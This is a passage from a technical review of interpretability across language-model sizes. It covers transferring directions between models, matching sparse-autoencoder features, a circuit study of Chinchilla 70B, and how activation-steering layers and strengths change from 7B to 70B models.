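Results also differ on what kind of map is needed. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, maps restricted to a rotation did worse than maps fitted on shuffled prompts, with an R² of −0.56 on TruthfulQA. But in *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) found that rotation worked best of five methods for carrying labelled features from Gemma-2-2B to models of up to 8B. The two results may be compatible, because a map's R² falls if it gets the scale or the average position wrong, while Puri and colleagues match features by angle, which doesn't depend on scale. They also fitted their maps on 500,000 pieces of text, compared with at most a few hundred questions in the other study.

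### When carrying saves work

Carrying a refusal direction from one model to another saves nothing, because the map between the models requires harmful and harmless prompts, and the same prompts can be used to build a native direction in the target model. With 16 prompts of each kind, a direction built in the target recovers 97% of the full native effect, and a carried one recovers 103%. The transfer is useful mainly as evidence that the models represent refusal in corresponding ways.

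Correctness and sentiment are different, because someone has to label which answers are correct or which reviews are positive. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid using labels in the target model by taking the main axis along which its activations vary. On ARC this recovered −14%, compared with 88% for the carried direction, which was about as good as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions. For sentiment, a probe carried over using ten unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one trained in the target on ten labelled reviews.

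The advantage of carrying a direction disappears as the number of labels grows. With 200 labelled ARC questions, a direction built in the target model recovers 109%, more than any carried direction. Carrying therefore makes most sense when the small model already has a well-tested tool and there are few labels for the large one.

The 110-pair study transferred only single directions and linear probes between models, and it ran its two largest models at 4 bits. Both choices limit what it shows about 70B models. It fitted the maps for those two models to their quantised activations, so the maps may have absorbed some of the distortion from quantisation and might not suit the same models at full precision. Rerunning one of the eight pairs at 16 bits would test this.

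None of the three tools predicts a model's own behaviour, either. A behaviour predictor from a 7B model is trained on labels of that model's behaviour, so even if it were mapped perfectly onto the 70B model, it would still predict the 7B model's mistakes.

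## Sparse-autoencoder features and circuits across model sizes

A map between two models carries over a direction that a researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features without anyone choosing them, so it allows a broader question: does a larger model have the same features as a smaller one? Circuits raise a similar question about computation. A circuit is a set of attention heads and neurons that together carry out a task. (An attention layer consists of many heads. Each looks up information from other tokens separately and adds its result to the residual stream.)

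The evidence on features comes mostly from models far smaller than 70B. There is a detailed circuit study of a 70B model, but the 7B model in the same family couldn't do the task.

### How to pair features from two models

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a vector in the model's activation space and, for every token, a number for how active the feature is. The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 500 in another. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a way to pair them:

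1. Take a dictionary for one layer of each model, and run both models on the same text.
2. Correlate the activity of every feature in one dictionary with that of every feature in the other, token by token. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features require about 268 million correlations.
3. Pair each feature with its most correlated partner.
4. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest tokens have none in common. Also drop pairs in which several features share one partner.
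5. Compare how the remaining features' vectors are arranged in the two models, and repeat the comparison with random pairs as a baseline.

The second step needs models that split text into the same tokens, which usually means models from one family. Lan and colleagues also tried pairing features by meaning alone, which worked for some examples but not consistently.

They use two scores for the last step. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of each set of vectors, finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly between the models, and averages their correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of features within each model and correlates the two sets of distances. Rotating or stretching one model's space has little effect on SVCCA, but stretching can lower the RSA score.

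Lan and colleagues tested analogous feature universality, the hypothesis that individual features can differ between models while their overall arrangement is similar. This is a weaker claim than that both models have the same features. As an example of a similar arrangement, they cite earlier studies that found features for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B. In their own comparisons, only 10% to 30% of feature pairs remained after filtering, so even a high score describes a minority of each dictionary.

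### Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure in *Semantic Convergence* to Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Gemma-2-9B (42 layers). They got these scores when each feature could have only one partner.

| Layers compared | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | about 0.35 | below 0.08 |
| Middle layers | 0.64–0.73 | 0.15–0.22 |
| Layer 39 of the 9B model | 0.37 on average | below 0.08 |

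Random pairs scored no more than 0.034 on SVCCA, so even the early layers match far better than chance. The gap between the two scores suggests that a linear map relates the matched features fairly well, but that the distances among those features differ between the models.

The best SVCCA score, 0.73, is for layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model. Matching by relative depth would pair layer 14 with layer 23. Lan and colleagues compared the same two models and reported 0.70 for layers 11 and 21, whereas relative depth would pair layer 11 with layer 18. Across the two results, the lower 2B layer is paired with the higher 9B layer, as we would expect if many combinations of middle layers score about equally well. The method can therefore show that the middles of the two models correspond, but it can't identify the matching layer to within three or four layers.

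Feature-matching scores peak in the middle layers, but in Wolfram and Schein's nearest-neighbour comparisons, early and late layers also match well. Those comparisons use the whole activation, whereas feature matching compares the vectors of a filtered set of features. Early layers probably have many features for particular words and punctuation marks, and the filters remove some of these. A low feature-matching score in early layers therefore doesn't mean that the two models do different things there.

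A result from Son and colleagues supports this reading. When they looked only at how strongly paired features correlate, some of the highest values were near the first and last layers: layer 2 of both models, layer 6 of both models, and layer 22 of the small model with layer 39 of the large one. Two features can respond to almost the same tokens even if their vectors have different neighbours. Lan and colleagues likewise found sets of feature pairs with an average correlation of 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

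The match also varies by subject. For features about nature and people together, Son and colleagues found a score of 0.63 at layer 10 of both models. For countries and people, at layers 10 and 19, the score was 0.03, lower than the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. They suggest that models rarely group countries with people. But Lan and colleagues also found a weak result for countries alone in another Gemma comparison, where the set had only 21 features, so small sets are a simpler explanation.

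Any vector from the 2B model would have to be mapped to the 9B model before use, and neither score measures whether a tool still works after the transfer. The results therefore don't support Son and colleagues' conclusion that people could build tools on the 2B model and deploy them unchanged on the 9B model.

### Splitting, dictionary size and random seeds

A low score can also come from the dictionaries, for example through feature splitting, where a single feature in one dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in another. Suppose that, over 10,000 tokens, the small model has one feature for month names, active on 120 of them. The large model has twelve, one for each month, and each is active on 10. If features are either on or off, the small model's feature has a correlation of 0.29 with each of the twelve, although together they match it exactly. A feature that splits into k equal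 parts has a correlation of roughly 1/√k with each part.

One-to-one matching keeps at most one of the twelve pairs and may match the other eleven features to unrelated ones. Son and colleagues also tried many-to-one matching, which let several features of the 2B model share a partner in the 9B model but gave each 2B feature only one partner. This method can detect features that merge in the larger model, but not features that split. Using it lowered their best SVCCA score slightly, from 0.73 to 0.69. Lan and colleagues tried many-to-one matching in both directions and found similar results.

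Feature splitting may result from dictionary size rather than a difference between the models, because a larger dictionary has more room for narrow features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets the number of features as a multiple of the activation width. With a multiple of 8, Llama-3.1-8B gets 32,768 features and the 70B model gets 65,536. Using 32,768 for both would reduce the 70B model's multiple to 4. Neither choice is clearly fairer, so a careful comparison would try both.

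Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested how dictionary size affects feature overlap within one model, Gemma-3-27B. Overlap here is the number of active features shared by two versions of a sentence, such as an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase. Replacing the dictionaries of about 16,000 features with ones of about 262,000 lowered the overlap throughout the model, but the curve across layers kept nearly the same shape. So when models have different dictionaries, it is safer to compare how a score changes with depth than its absolute level.

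Dictionaries trained on the same model also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between training runs. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They found such differences in three models and with several kinds of autoencoder. The newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active, was less consistent than the older type trained with a penalty on activity.

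*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another training run. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, though, unstable features often covered the same small region of activation space in every run, so the result above doesn't mean that 70% of the features are noise.

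A two-dimensional case shows how that can happen. Suppose a concept occupies a plane rather than a line. One training run might produce vectors in that plane at 0 and 90 degrees, and another might produce vectors at 45 and 135 degrees. Both pairs span the same plane, but no vector in one pair has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a vector in the other, so none of them match under a strict matching rule.

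A comparison between 7B and 70B needs a baseline within each model. A researcher could train two dictionaries on each model, with different seeds, and count how many features match within a model and how many match across sizes. If 30% match within each model and 25% match across sizes, model size explains little of the mismatch. Without the baseline, the 25% would look like strong evidence that the larger model represents things differently. Counting only features that recur across seeds would further reduce the effect of seed variation.

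Raw similarity scores can be misleading. Lan and colleagues compared layer 25 of Llama 3-8B-Instruct with layer 25 of Llama 3.1-8B, a closely related model of the same size. Only 7% of feature pairs survived the filters, and the SVCCA score was 0.3, well below the 0.70 for Gemma models that differ fourfold in size. The Llama dictionaries differed in size (65,536 and 32,768 features) and activation function, and layer 25 of 32 is fairly late, where scores tend to be lower. Either the dictionary differences or the layer's depth could affect the score more than model size does.

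### Feature labels at three model sizes

If features are hard to match by their activity, an alternative is to match them by their labels, which a language model usually writes after reading the texts that activate each feature most. Karne tested how far to trust these labels, using Gemma-3 models with 1B, 12B and 27B parameters.

The texts were 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because it has both Latin and Cyrillic scripts, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing the words. Karne first measured how much the features active at the last token overlapped between different versions of a sentence. In the 27B model, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39% of their combined active features on average, against 13% for unrelated sentences. The overlap peaked at 57% somewhat below the middle of the model.

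Karne then plotted these curves against relative depth for all three sizes. They had broadly the same shape, though the 1B curve was noisier. Changing the script always affected the features less than changing the language, and overlap from shared meaning stayed well above the baseline. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B with a different kind of dictionary. These results modestly support matching layers by relative depth, but each model is compared only with itself, so the curves would look the same even if the features behind them had no counterparts in the other models.

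The labels were less reliable. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described a subject, such as "musical instruments". The miss rate is how often such a feature was inactive on the same sentence in Serbian. The table averages this rate over the two Serbian scripts and uses Gemini's labels for all three model sizes.

| Relative depth | 1B | 12B | 27B |
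|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 13.8% | 23.2% | 19.5% |
| About half | 35.6% | 20.4% | 21.8% |
| About two thirds | 36.8% | 26.0% | 22.3% |
| About 85% | 53.8% | 32.6% | 26.3% |

At the deepest of these layers, rewording the sentence in English caused misses only 6% to 10% of the time. The Serbian miss rate is higher deep in the network than a quarter of the way up at every model size, and the gap is much larger in the smallest model, where the deep-layer rate has a confidence interval of 43% to 67%. Checking a label at 1B would therefore make late layers at 27B look worse than they are.

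Some of these misses occur because the labels are too narrow. Karne inspected 60 misses in the 27B model and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the others, the feature had responded to the English and Russian versions for some reason the label doesn't mention. Two features with the same label, one at 7B and one at 70B, may therefore do quite different things, so anyone pairing them should also compare their activity on varied text.

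### What a comparison with a 70B model would need

None of these feature studies includes a 70B model. The largest matched pair is Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and the largest single model is Gemma-3-27B. The studies therefore don't show whether the features of an 8B Llama model reappear at 70B. Testing this would require dictionaries for both models, trained in the same way on the same kind of text.

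The smaller half of such a pair exists, because *Llama Scope* (2024) provides dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, and Karne used them at all 32 layers. The larger half is expensive. A dictionary stores one vector for reading each feature and another for writing it, so at 8 times the width:

- 8B: 2 × 4,096 × 32,768 ≈ 0.27 billion weights per layer, or 8.6 billion for 32 layers
- 70B: 2 × 8,192 × 65,536 ≈ 1.07 billion weights per layer, or 86 billion for 80 layers

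Dictionaries for every layer of the 70B model would have more weights than the model itself. Training a dictionary for a single layer takes much less compute, but the layer has to be chosen before training, and a dictionary at the wrong depth could make features seem missing when they are in another layer. The broad plateau in the Gemma comparison suggests that a middle layer is the safest starting point. Training dictionaries for three or four layers of the 8B model and one layer of the 70B model would show whether the match between the models depends much on the choice of layer.

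### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

As early as 2023, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al.) applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a 70B Google DeepMind model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. The study examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. To answer by letter, the model must work out which option is correct and then find its letter. The study covered only the second step.

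They used two methods that researchers had developed on much smaller models.

- **Logit attribution** uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Multiplying one head's output by the model's output matrix shows how much that head directly raises the score of A, B, C or D.
- **Activation patching** replaces a head's output with its output on another question, whose correct letter is different. If the model's answer moves toward the other letter, the head matters.

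Out of 5,200 components (5,120 heads and 80 feed-forward layers), 45 accounted for 80% of the direct contribution to the correct letter's score. Patching all 45 at once carried over most of the model's performance. Lieberum and colleagues found that some heads, such as head 18 in layer 24, collect information from the text of the correct option and bring it to the last token. "Correct letter" heads, such as head 62 in layer 40, use that information to attend to the matching letter and raise its score. Head 18 is one of the 45, but patching it has a much larger effect than its direct contribution would suggest, mostly because the correct-letter heads use its output.

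Explaining how the correct-letter heads recognise the right letter was harder. On ordinary questions, three dimensions of the vectors these heads use for matching were enough to reproduce their behaviour. Those dimensions seemed to encode something like "the second item in a list". But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect, so part of what they encode must be specific to the usual letters. The methods for locating a circuit worked again at 70B, but the explanation of what the circuit computes was only partial.

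The study by Lieberum and colleagues can't show whether the circuit in Chinchilla 70B also exists in a smaller model, because Chinchilla 7B can't do the task. When the models had to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, the 7B model got 26% right, about the same as guessing, while the 70B model got 68%. The 7B model also failed an artificial version that required no knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability appears only at 70B because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard. A newer 7B model that can answer by letter would make the comparison possible.

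### Attention design and the size of a circuit

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of attention affects how widely circuits spread across components more than model size does. The usual expectation is that circuits spread over more components as models grow. In Pythia models, every head has its own keys and values, the vectors that determine which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 28 heads in each layer share four sets, seven heads to a set.

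Venkatesh tested three tasks: completing "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary", continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens (called induction), and recalling facts. For each task, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage. The count for facts uses questions that all three models in a family can answer.

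| Model | Top head's layer for names | Heads for names | Heads for induction | Heads for facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8 of 12 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12 of 24 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16 of 32 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23 of 24 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 of 28 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 28 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Layers are numbered from 0. Pythia-160M can't do the induction task. The Qwen counts are far lower and hardly grow from 1.5B to 7B. Venkatesh concludes that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to analyse than people assume.

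The counts probably exaggerate the difference. Venkatesh notes that disabling one shared set disrupts every head that uses it, so one removal in Qwen2.5-7B can affect seven heads, and six could affect 42, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. The total number of heads also matters. Removing 135 heads from Pythia-160M removes almost all of its 144, whereas 93 is 9% of the heads in Pythia-6.9B.

The choice of questions also changes the result. When Venkatesh used every fact that Pythia-6.9B knows, including harder ones, the count fell from 93 to 4. If each model has its own set of questions, a difference between sizes could therefore come from the questions. The two families also differ in training data and tokenizer, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of attention design.

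The concentration in layer 0 could also reflect a model's general dependence on its first layer, since Lad and colleagues found that damage there is catastrophic. Removing a shared set from that layer might ruin name completion and factual recall because later layers depend on the set, rather than because it holds a circuit for either task. Venkatesh's control doesn't rule this out because it removed a random head from a middle layer. Measuring how well the damaged model predicts ordinary text would be a better check.

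Venkatesh also reports a sudden change in factual recall between 0.5B and 1.5B, but the evidence is inconsistent. The 0.5B model needs eight removals according to the text, but one according to the results table. A separate test does support a change of location. Disabling all attention in layer 0 cuts accuracy by 36% at 0.5B, but by 97% at 1.5B and 93% at 7B.

The name-completion results are mixed on which layers to compare. In Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, the top head is halfway through the layers, as the proportional rule predicts. But in Qwen2.5, it is in the last layer at 0.5B and the first layer at 1.5B. Qwen2.5-72B would be the obvious next test because it uses the same kind of attention and has 80 layers, but the study includes no models larger than 7B.

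### Why the same algorithm can use different heads

Even if two models run the same algorithm, the heads that carry it out will usually have different numbers. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the layer's output. Which head takes on a given role during training is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 18 in a layer of 64 to do what head 18 does in another model.

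The layer isn't fixed either, because anything a head writes stays in the residual stream until something overwrites it. Induction is the simplest example. Suppose the text contains "A B" and later "A" again. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "B" records that "A" came before it. At the second "A", another head attends to that position and predicts "B". The copying head must be in an earlier layer than the predicting head, but any two layers in that order will do. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs of layers, and an 80-layer model has 3,160.

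Training favors some of these pairs over others, because a head can only use information that earlier layers have prepared, and its output is only useful if enough layers remain to process it. This tends to keep roles in a similar order and may keep them at roughly similar relative depths. In Chinchilla, the collecting head is about 30% of the way up and the main correct-letter head about 50%. If those proportions held, a 32-layer model that can answer by letter would have similar heads near layers 10 and 16. Several heads can also share a role, or take over when another is disabled, so a search for a single counterpart may fail even when the algorithm is present.

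A researcher should therefore look for a head by what it does. For induction, Venkatesh measured how much attention each head pays to the token after the earlier match, which works in a model of any size. For the last steps of a circuit, the logit attribution that Lieberum and colleagues used scores all 5,120 heads from one run per prompt, so it is practical to search every layer of a 70B model. Patching is slower, but researchers can limit it to the heads that score highest and those that feed into them.

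## Steering larger models

Steering tests whether a chosen direction can change what a model writes. A researcher who has steered a 7B model toward positive sentiment, for example, can look for a counterpart at 70B by building a direction from the larger model itself. In published tests on concepts and behaviours, that direction usually works too, though it often needs a different layer and strength. A high probe score is poor evidence that a direction will steer the model.

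### Why a readable direction may not steer

Probing only requires the information to be in the activations, but steering also requires later layers to use it, and training a probe doesn't test whether they do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer represents true statements as (2, 1) and false ones as (−2, −1), and that whether the model outputs "true" or "false" depends only on the second number. A probe can classify every statement correctly from either number, but steering works only on the second. Adding 3 to the first number of a false statement gives (1, −1), and the output is still "false". Adding 3 to the second number instead gives (−2, 2), which changes the output to "true".

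More generally, if later layers respond to an activation h roughly as u · h, adding a direction v at strength α changes their response by

u · (h + αv) − u · h = α (u · v)

A direction at right angles to u has no effect at any strength, however well it separates the two classes.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) tests a direction for authority, which might influence whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. A direction built on facts about states detected authority in prompts about countries almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995, and the same held in reverse. But when the researchers added a direction built on one set of facts to prompts about the other, at each of the model's 28 layers, the largest effect was 0.038, which they call negligible. A probe's accuracy on new data therefore doesn't show that its direction will steer the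 model there.

A readable direction can also have the opposite of the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a 160M model that does worse than chance on a task with repeated names. One direction encodes whether a name has already appeared, which made it a plausible cause of the errors. But accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.230 as the researchers subtracted up to four times the direction.

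Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, conclude more broadly that models share information about whether they will answer a question correctly, but barely use it. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and the probes were right 66% of the time when tested on other models. When they removed the part of the activations that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed, depending on the test.

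That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the probes had found very little, and removing it should change few answers. A model could also represent how likely it is to be right without using that to choose its answer. The study includes Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as a check on how similar activations are, so the ablation result is mainly about smaller models.

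Readout can sometimes predict how well steering works. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a linear readout score correlates at 0.86 to 0.91 with how far steering raises the probability of a target word. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures, and found that how well a vector separates its two classes does not predict whether it steers. The papers use different measures, so their results don't strictly conflict, but single words may be an easier case than traits.

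### Contrastive activation addition on Llama models

The best-studied way to build a steering direction is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Researchers run the model on two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that doesn't. The direction is the difference between the activations at those two letters, averaged over many questions. To steer the model, researchers multiply the direction by a chosen number and add it to the activations at every token after the prompt.

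Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the 7B and 13B chat models. In the 13B model, steering with a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of a hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.78, but did not increase sycophancy (0.63 before, 0.60 after). The best layer for steering was 13 of 32 at 7B and 14 or 15 of 40 at 13B, where the same relative depth would be layer 16. For the behaviours studied, the two classes of activations became visibly separate about a third of the way through the layers (at layer 10 of the 7B model in one case), a few layers before steering worked best.

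Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, extended the test to 70B for a single behaviour, refusal. The best layer stayed at about 0.4 of the depth, which is layer 13 of 32 or layer 32 of 80. The peak effect got smaller with size, and they summarised it with a curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

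The fitted curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. So even on the paper's own fit, over 90% of the decline happens between 7B and 13B. The curve also has three constants and was fitted to only three models, which leaves no data to test its shape.

Hao, Panda and colleagues got a different result with newer models. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), they steered the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct on personality traits, political bias, honesty and several other behaviours.

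| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 15 of 32 | 29 of 80 |
| Relative depth | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Multipliers that increase the behaviour | up to 2 | up to 6 |
| Change in MMLU score at multiplier 2 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

Matching layers by relative depth would put the larger model's best layer at 37 or 38, which is off by eight or nine layers. The peak effect is the same at both sizes, but the 70B model needs a larger multiplier to reach it. Hao and colleagues describe its curve as a horizontally stretched version of the 8B curve.

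A wider curve at 70B could explain the decline in the Llama 2 models. If the curve is about three times as wide as at 8B, a multiplier of 1 at 70B has roughly the same effect as a multiplier of one third at 8B, and comparing the models at equal multipliers will make the larger one look harder to steer. This explanation is untested, because the two studies used different generations of Llama and different behaviours.

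It is less clear whether larger models tolerate steering better. Hao and colleagues say they do, and on unfamiliar prompts the 70B model's text did stay coherent at higher steering strengths. But Llama 3 70B itself judged the coherence, and the MMLU scores in the table, which are for directions built from 89 examples, are evidence for the opposite. With directions built from a single example, MMLU scores fell by 31% for the 8B model and 60% for the 70B model.

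### Setting the strength

A steering multiplier of 2 can have different effects in two models, because the size of the added vector also depends on the length of the direction, and its effect depends on how large the activations already are. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activation norms (the lengths of the activation vectors) grow exponentially with depth in every model it tested, and that the pattern of growth differs even between models in the same family.

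Armstrong and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction of the typical norm at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + α × m × v / ‖v‖

Here v is the direction and m is the median norm of the residual stream at that layer on ordinary text. Because v is divided by its own length, only α and m determine the size of the push.

Suppose that the median norm is 10 at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and 25 at layer 40 of the 70B model. (These norms are invented, but 0.8 is the strength that Armstrong and colleagues used for both models.)

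- **8B:** the push has length 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- **70B:** the push has length 0.8 × 25 = 20.
- **The 8B push copied to 70B:** 8 / 25 = 0.32, which is probably too weak. Even at 0.4, the 70B model's own refusal direction affected fewer than half of the harmless requests.
- **The 70B push copied to 8B:** 20 / 10 = 2.0, far above the highest strength in the study, 1.2.

A published CAA multiplier c converts to this unit as α = c‖v‖ / m. If the direction v in the 70B model has length 5, a multiplier of 4 gives a push of 20.

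The median is safer than the mean when a few tokens have extreme norms. If five tokens have norms of 23, 24, 25, 26 and 900, the median is 25 and the mean is about 200. With a strength of 0.8 times the mean, the added steering vector would have a norm of about 160, over six times that of a typical activation. Another solution, used in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), is to scale the steering vector at each token to that token's own norm.

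Scaling makes strengths comparable, but Armstrong and colleagues' working strengths still vary. As in the transfer tests, each working strength is the lowest one tried (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2) at which the native refusal direction works on at least half of the harmless requests.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.4 (1B) | 0.8 (8B) | 0.8 (70B) |
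| Qwen2.5 | 0.2 (1.5B) | 0.4 (7B) | 0.8 (72B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.4 (2B) | 0.4 (9B) | 0.1 (27B) |

The strength needed rises with size in Qwen, levels off in Llama and drops in Gemma, so no correction for size would work for all three. The Qwen comparison also mixes size with depth, since the 72B model was steered three quarters of the way through its layers and the others halfway. The thresholds are also known only roughly. The threshold for Qwen2.5-7B lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the one for the 72B model between 0.4 and 0.8, so the larger model might need almost the same strength or nearly four times as much. Even the same strength can have different effects in different models. At 0.8, the direction works on 99% of requests in Llama-3.1-8B and 71% in the 70B model.

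Scaling the steering push to the norm can be misleading near the output. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the norm in a 2B model jumps from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. The study's coefficients scale with the norm, so the same coefficient produced a push about 2.5 times as large at layer 24. The text became incoherent there, although the two pushes were apparently equal as a fraction of the norm.

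A different unit of steering strength may suit sparse-autoencoder features. *SharedSAE* (2026) measures strength in multiples of a feature's typical strong activation in each model. Three models of equal width responded almost identically to the same strength in this unit. But 7B and 70B models differ in width, so the result may not extend to them.

For a new 70B model, the small model's α is best treated as a starting point. Trying half that value, double it and a few values beyond that range takes little effort, and it helps avoid concluding that a direction doesn't work when α was just too small.

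### Concept steering up to 72B

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran the widest test of native steering that scales the strength this way, using 17 models from 0.6B to 72B parameters, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. For a concept such as Paris, they averaged the activations over sentences about it and subtracted a neutral average. They then added the resulting direction while the model processed neutral prompts, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of words for Paris relative to words for Tokyo.

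The first experiment steered the models at different relative strengths. It added the raw direction with the same multiplier at the same relative depth in every model, but the direction's length varied between 12% and 27% of the residual norm, with no clear relation to size. With these unequal strengths, the effect on the probability of a single target token grew steadily from 0.6B to 14B in the Qwen3 family, so steerability appeared to emerge with size.

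They then scaled the steering strength to the norm, chose each model's layer and strength using one set of concepts, and tested on others. Steering worked at every size. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of size, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so there may be no trend or a moderate one. Correcting any one of three choices (the units, the measure of success, or the fixed layer and strength) was enough to make the original trend disappear, so units alone don't explain it.

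The native directions also worked in the largest models. The log-probability gap widened by 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B and by 7.1 in Qwen2.5-72B, both clearly above zero. If these are natural logarithms, an increase of 4.5 multiplies the ratio of Paris's probability to Tokyo's by about 90. Wu and colleagues caution against reading a size trend into these numbers, because they searched the large models on a coarser grid and the models come from different families.

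The large models ran at 4 or 8 bits, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, was also run at full precision as a check. Its effect was 4.9 at one precision and 4.3 at the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. This is some reassurance about the quantised 70B results elsewhere, though the check doesn't cover 4-bit weights.

The best steering layer was about 80% of the way up in every Qwen3 model from 0.6B to 14B. This supports comparing layers by relative depth, but CAA worked best in Llama 2 much lower, at 40%. The best depth may depend on the kind of effect. Making a model say "Paris" requires only a push toward certain words, which late layers can supply. Changing which answer it picks in a multiple-choice question may require more of the model's layers to act on the push.

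The best layer to steer also depends on the model family. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran CAA for the same seven behaviours on four models of 7B or 8B. The best layers were between 0.35 and 0.52 of the depth in the two Llama models and Mistral-7B, but between 0.63 and 0.70 in Qwen2.5-7B. A relative depth taken from Llama would have been a poor guide for Qwen, a model of about the same size, let alone for one ten times larger.

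### Three methods that depend on the model

The most discouraging evidence on steering comes from *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Most of the tests used models with 1.5B to 70B parameters, and one model had 72B.

- **DoLa** tries to make answers more factual. It compares the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen in between.
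- **Function vectors** capture a task, such as giving the capital of a country. The researcher averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that contain worked examples, adds them together, and adds the sum to the residual stream on a prompt without examples.
- **Task vectors** do a similar job more directly. The researcher saves the residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples, and puts it in place of the residual stream on a prompt without them.

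DoLa changes the final probabilities and adds no direction, so it isn't steering in this report's sense, but its results are relevant to whether a finding about layers holds in other models. On TruthfulQA, eight of the ten models tested gained nothing in the main results, and three of those got worse. On FACTOR, a test of factual completions of news articles, seven of the ten gained nothing. The clearest gains were in Llama 1, the only family in the original DoLa paper.

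Three families in this test had both a small and a large model. The table shows the change in TruthfulQA accuracy in percentage points. Each cell gives the figure from the main results, then the figure from the appendix, which lists different unsteered scores for three of the models.

| Family | 7B or 8B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 / +0.4 | −3 / −1.0 |
| Llama 3 | 0 / −0.3 | 0 / −1.5 |
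| Qwen2 | −2 / +1.8 | −5 / −5.0 |

The large models do no better than the small ones and usually do worse. But the researchers searched groups of layers covering a quarter of the depth in large models and half in small ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. On FACTOR, the large models' scores changed by at most one point in either direction. Model family also matters, since at around 7B the TruthfulQA change ranges from −2 points in Qwen2 to +6 in Llama 1.

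Da Silva and colleagues attribute the failures to DoLa's assumption that the correct answer gains probability gradually through the layers. In many models, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both start to rise at the same late layer, so comparing with an earlier layer doesn't help to tell them apart.

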